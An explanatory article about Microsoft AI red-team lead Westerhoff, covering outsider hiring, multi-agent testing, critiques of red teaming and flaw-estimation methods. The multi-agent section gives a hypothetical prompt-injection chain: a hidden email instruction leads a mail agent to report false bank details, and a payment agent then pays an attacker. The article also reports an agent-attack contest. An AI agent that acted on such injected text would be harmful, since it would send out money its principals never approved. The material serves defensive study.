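Westerhoff told the AI Summit Series that she was "probably an emblem" of the new perspectives AI security needs. She argued that security specialists who talk only to one another won't know enough about a field such as banking to judge how serious a flaw would be there. She also said her team was trying to push "deeper into the tails of the bell curve", meaning the unusual situations that most users never meet. People with different experience will presumably think of different situations.

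Westerhoff wants to keep AI security within cybersecurity, yet she looks outside the field for staff. Her interviews suggest a way to reconcile the two, though she doesn't put it this way. Outsiders help to find failures, and the team can then use established security concepts to explain the consequences. For example, a neuroscientist might think of a strange prompt that gets a model to reveal payroll data, and an executive could understand why the leak matters without knowing any neuroscience.

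There is little evidence that outsiders find more failures. A fair trial would give a team of security engineers and a mixed team the same product and the same number of hours, then compare the serious failures each found. Until someone runs that trial, the best argument for including outsiders is Siva Kumar's, that they can judge answers a security engineer cannot.

Specialists are also scarce. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (2026), which describes an April workshop, says that generative AI has spread faster than the infrastructure for testing it responsibly. The workshop covered how to test on a larger scale while still using human expertise.

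### Tests for AI systems that interact

When Sullivan asked which new tool she would like the red team to have, Westerhoff chose "a method, not a tool". She was interested in ways to manipulate how AI systems, especially agents, interact, and said these methods "break our understanding of cybersecurity". She had time for only a short answer and gave no example.

Suppose a company has one agent that reads incoming mail and another that pays invoices. An attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction, and the mail agent writes in its daily summary that a supplier has changed its bank account. The payment agent acts on the summary and sends the money to the attacker. Testers would see the theft only if they ran both agents together. If they tested each agent separately, they would see the mail agent write an inaccurate summary, which might not look serious, and the payment agent act correctly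 on an internal message. With ten agents, there are 45 pairs to test, as well as longer chains.

Researchers elsewhere in the company began studying the subject within a year. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) is about what breaks when agents interact at scale. There is no sign that Westerhoff's remark prompted this work, and the problem was becoming obvious to anyone who worked with agents.

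More generally, Westerhoff wants a testing method sound enough to handle questions nobody has thought of yet. It would be hard to know in advance that a method was that good. Her team has reason to be cautious, since GPT-4 made the team's earlier tools useless almost immediately.

### Threats in the headlines

Sullivan also asked which headline-grabbing AI threat was mostly hot air. Westerhoff declined to choose one. She said people should pay attention to all of them, and that as a red team lead she loved a good question she could try to answer in real life.

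She gave this answer in a round of 30-second questions, and it fits her job, because a tester who has already decided that a threat is imaginary will not look hard for it. She did not say that all the threats in the news are real or equally likely. In the AI Summit Series interview, she said she hoped the event would demystify "some of the hype" around AI vulnerabilities, so she evidently thinks some claims are overhyped, though she did not say which.

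Her answer also doesn't give a view on catastrophic risk. Her team tests for loss of control and for help with weapons, but testing for a danger doesn't imply an estimate of how likely it is. Sprocket Security's summary of her Ahead of the Breach interview presents a move from abstract AI risk to "tangible, real-world abuse cases" as a theme. That summary is the podcast's own, and it describes what her testers try to verify more than what she expects to happen.

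Westerhoff has not publicly forecast when AI will reach a given level of ability or how likely a disaster is. She came closest on the Microsoft Research podcast, where she said that AI agents will help network defenders. She has also taken no public position on any particular law or regulation. When Sullivan asked how to involve policymakers, Westerhoff described the field as collaborative, admitted that she was "pretty biased", and proposed no rules.

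### Doubts about red teaming

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which Westerhoff co-wrote, acknowledges that some researchers doubt AI red teaming achieves much. The works it cites include a 2024 paper in which Feffer and colleagues considered whether red teaming is a silver bullet or "security theater", a term for measures that reassure people without protecting them. They found that the term "red teaming" was used for exercises with different targets, testers and methods, often with only a vague purpose. They accepted that companies might use red teaming well in private, but objected to presenting it as a remedy for every risk.

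CyberScoop had made the complaint about inconsistency earlier, describing AI red teaming as "essentially undefined" after a large public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. Two years later, at DEF CON 33, Jessica Ji and Evelyn Yee gave a talk for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on how two groups can both be called red teams and get completely different results. HackerOne's *DEF CON 33* lists the choices they identified, including whom the testers imitate, how skilled they are, how long they have, and whether the system's guardrails are switched on.

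Westerhoff's team attacks products before their guardrails are in place, so its findings apply to a version that customers will never use. The findings help the engineers, but comparing them with a test of another company's finished product would make Microsoft's product look worse than it is.

A fixed procedure makes results easier to compare. NetSPI, a security company that has tested Microsoft's AI products, uses a framework with set criteria and had completed 28 tests with it. Microsoft's Daniel Moore says on NetSPI's website that testing without such criteria would be "completely ad-hoc" and would give no confidence in the results. The page is advertising, but his point is reasonable. However, a fixed procedure mostly finds what its designers expected, so it is a poor way to find rare cases.

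The effectiveness of red teaming is also hard to measure. Martin said that company boards ask how much harm a security measure will prevent and whether it is worth the cost, questions that cybersecurity specialists find very hard to answer. Counting doesn't help much, because the number of operations shows only how busy a team was, and a short list of flaws could mean either a safe product or poor testing.

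The most serious doubt is about how much a clean result proves. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 conversations, testers who hold 1,000 similar conversations have only about a 10% chance of seeing one. If customers then hold a million conversations a day, about 100 of those will include a dangerous answer. Skilled testers should do better because they look where failures are likely, but nobody can say how much better.

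### Finding failures and counting them

Westerhoff sees her team as an indicator light and leaves measurement to others. This view answers part of this criticism, although she did not offer it as a reply. If two red teams find different failures in the same product, both findings are correct and engineers can fix both failures.

A public contest shows how much the two kinds of result can differ. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) described attacks on 50 agents from ten leading AI developers in a contest on Gray Swan Arena, a platform run by a company that Zou co-founded. Zou reported a success rate of 100%, which presumably means that every agent failed at least once. Zou also reported one policy violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. With 60,000 violations in total, that implies about 1.5 million chats. Customers would not see even that 4% rate, because the contestants were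 trying to make the agents fail.

Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models, so the examples were still useful warnings to the makers of other products.

Westerhoff's distinction is less helpful when the testers find nothing, because an executive may take a clean report as good news. Measurement can't fully correct that impression, since staff can count only failures that somebody has thought to look for. Zou argues that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security for this reason, and because their attacks do not adapt to the system under test. Measurement therefore depends on red teamers to discover which failures to count, and it can leave out the ones they miss.

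Two red teams could estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered in a product by testing it separately and comparing their findings. Ecologists count fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with ten on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws. Since it found 15, the total is probably about 30. Together the teams know of 25, which leaves about five undiscovered.

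The true number would probably be higher, since both teams would tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. The estimate would be more reliable if the teams had different backgrounds, because they would be less likely to miss the same flaws. That is also a good reason to hire people from outside cybersecurity.
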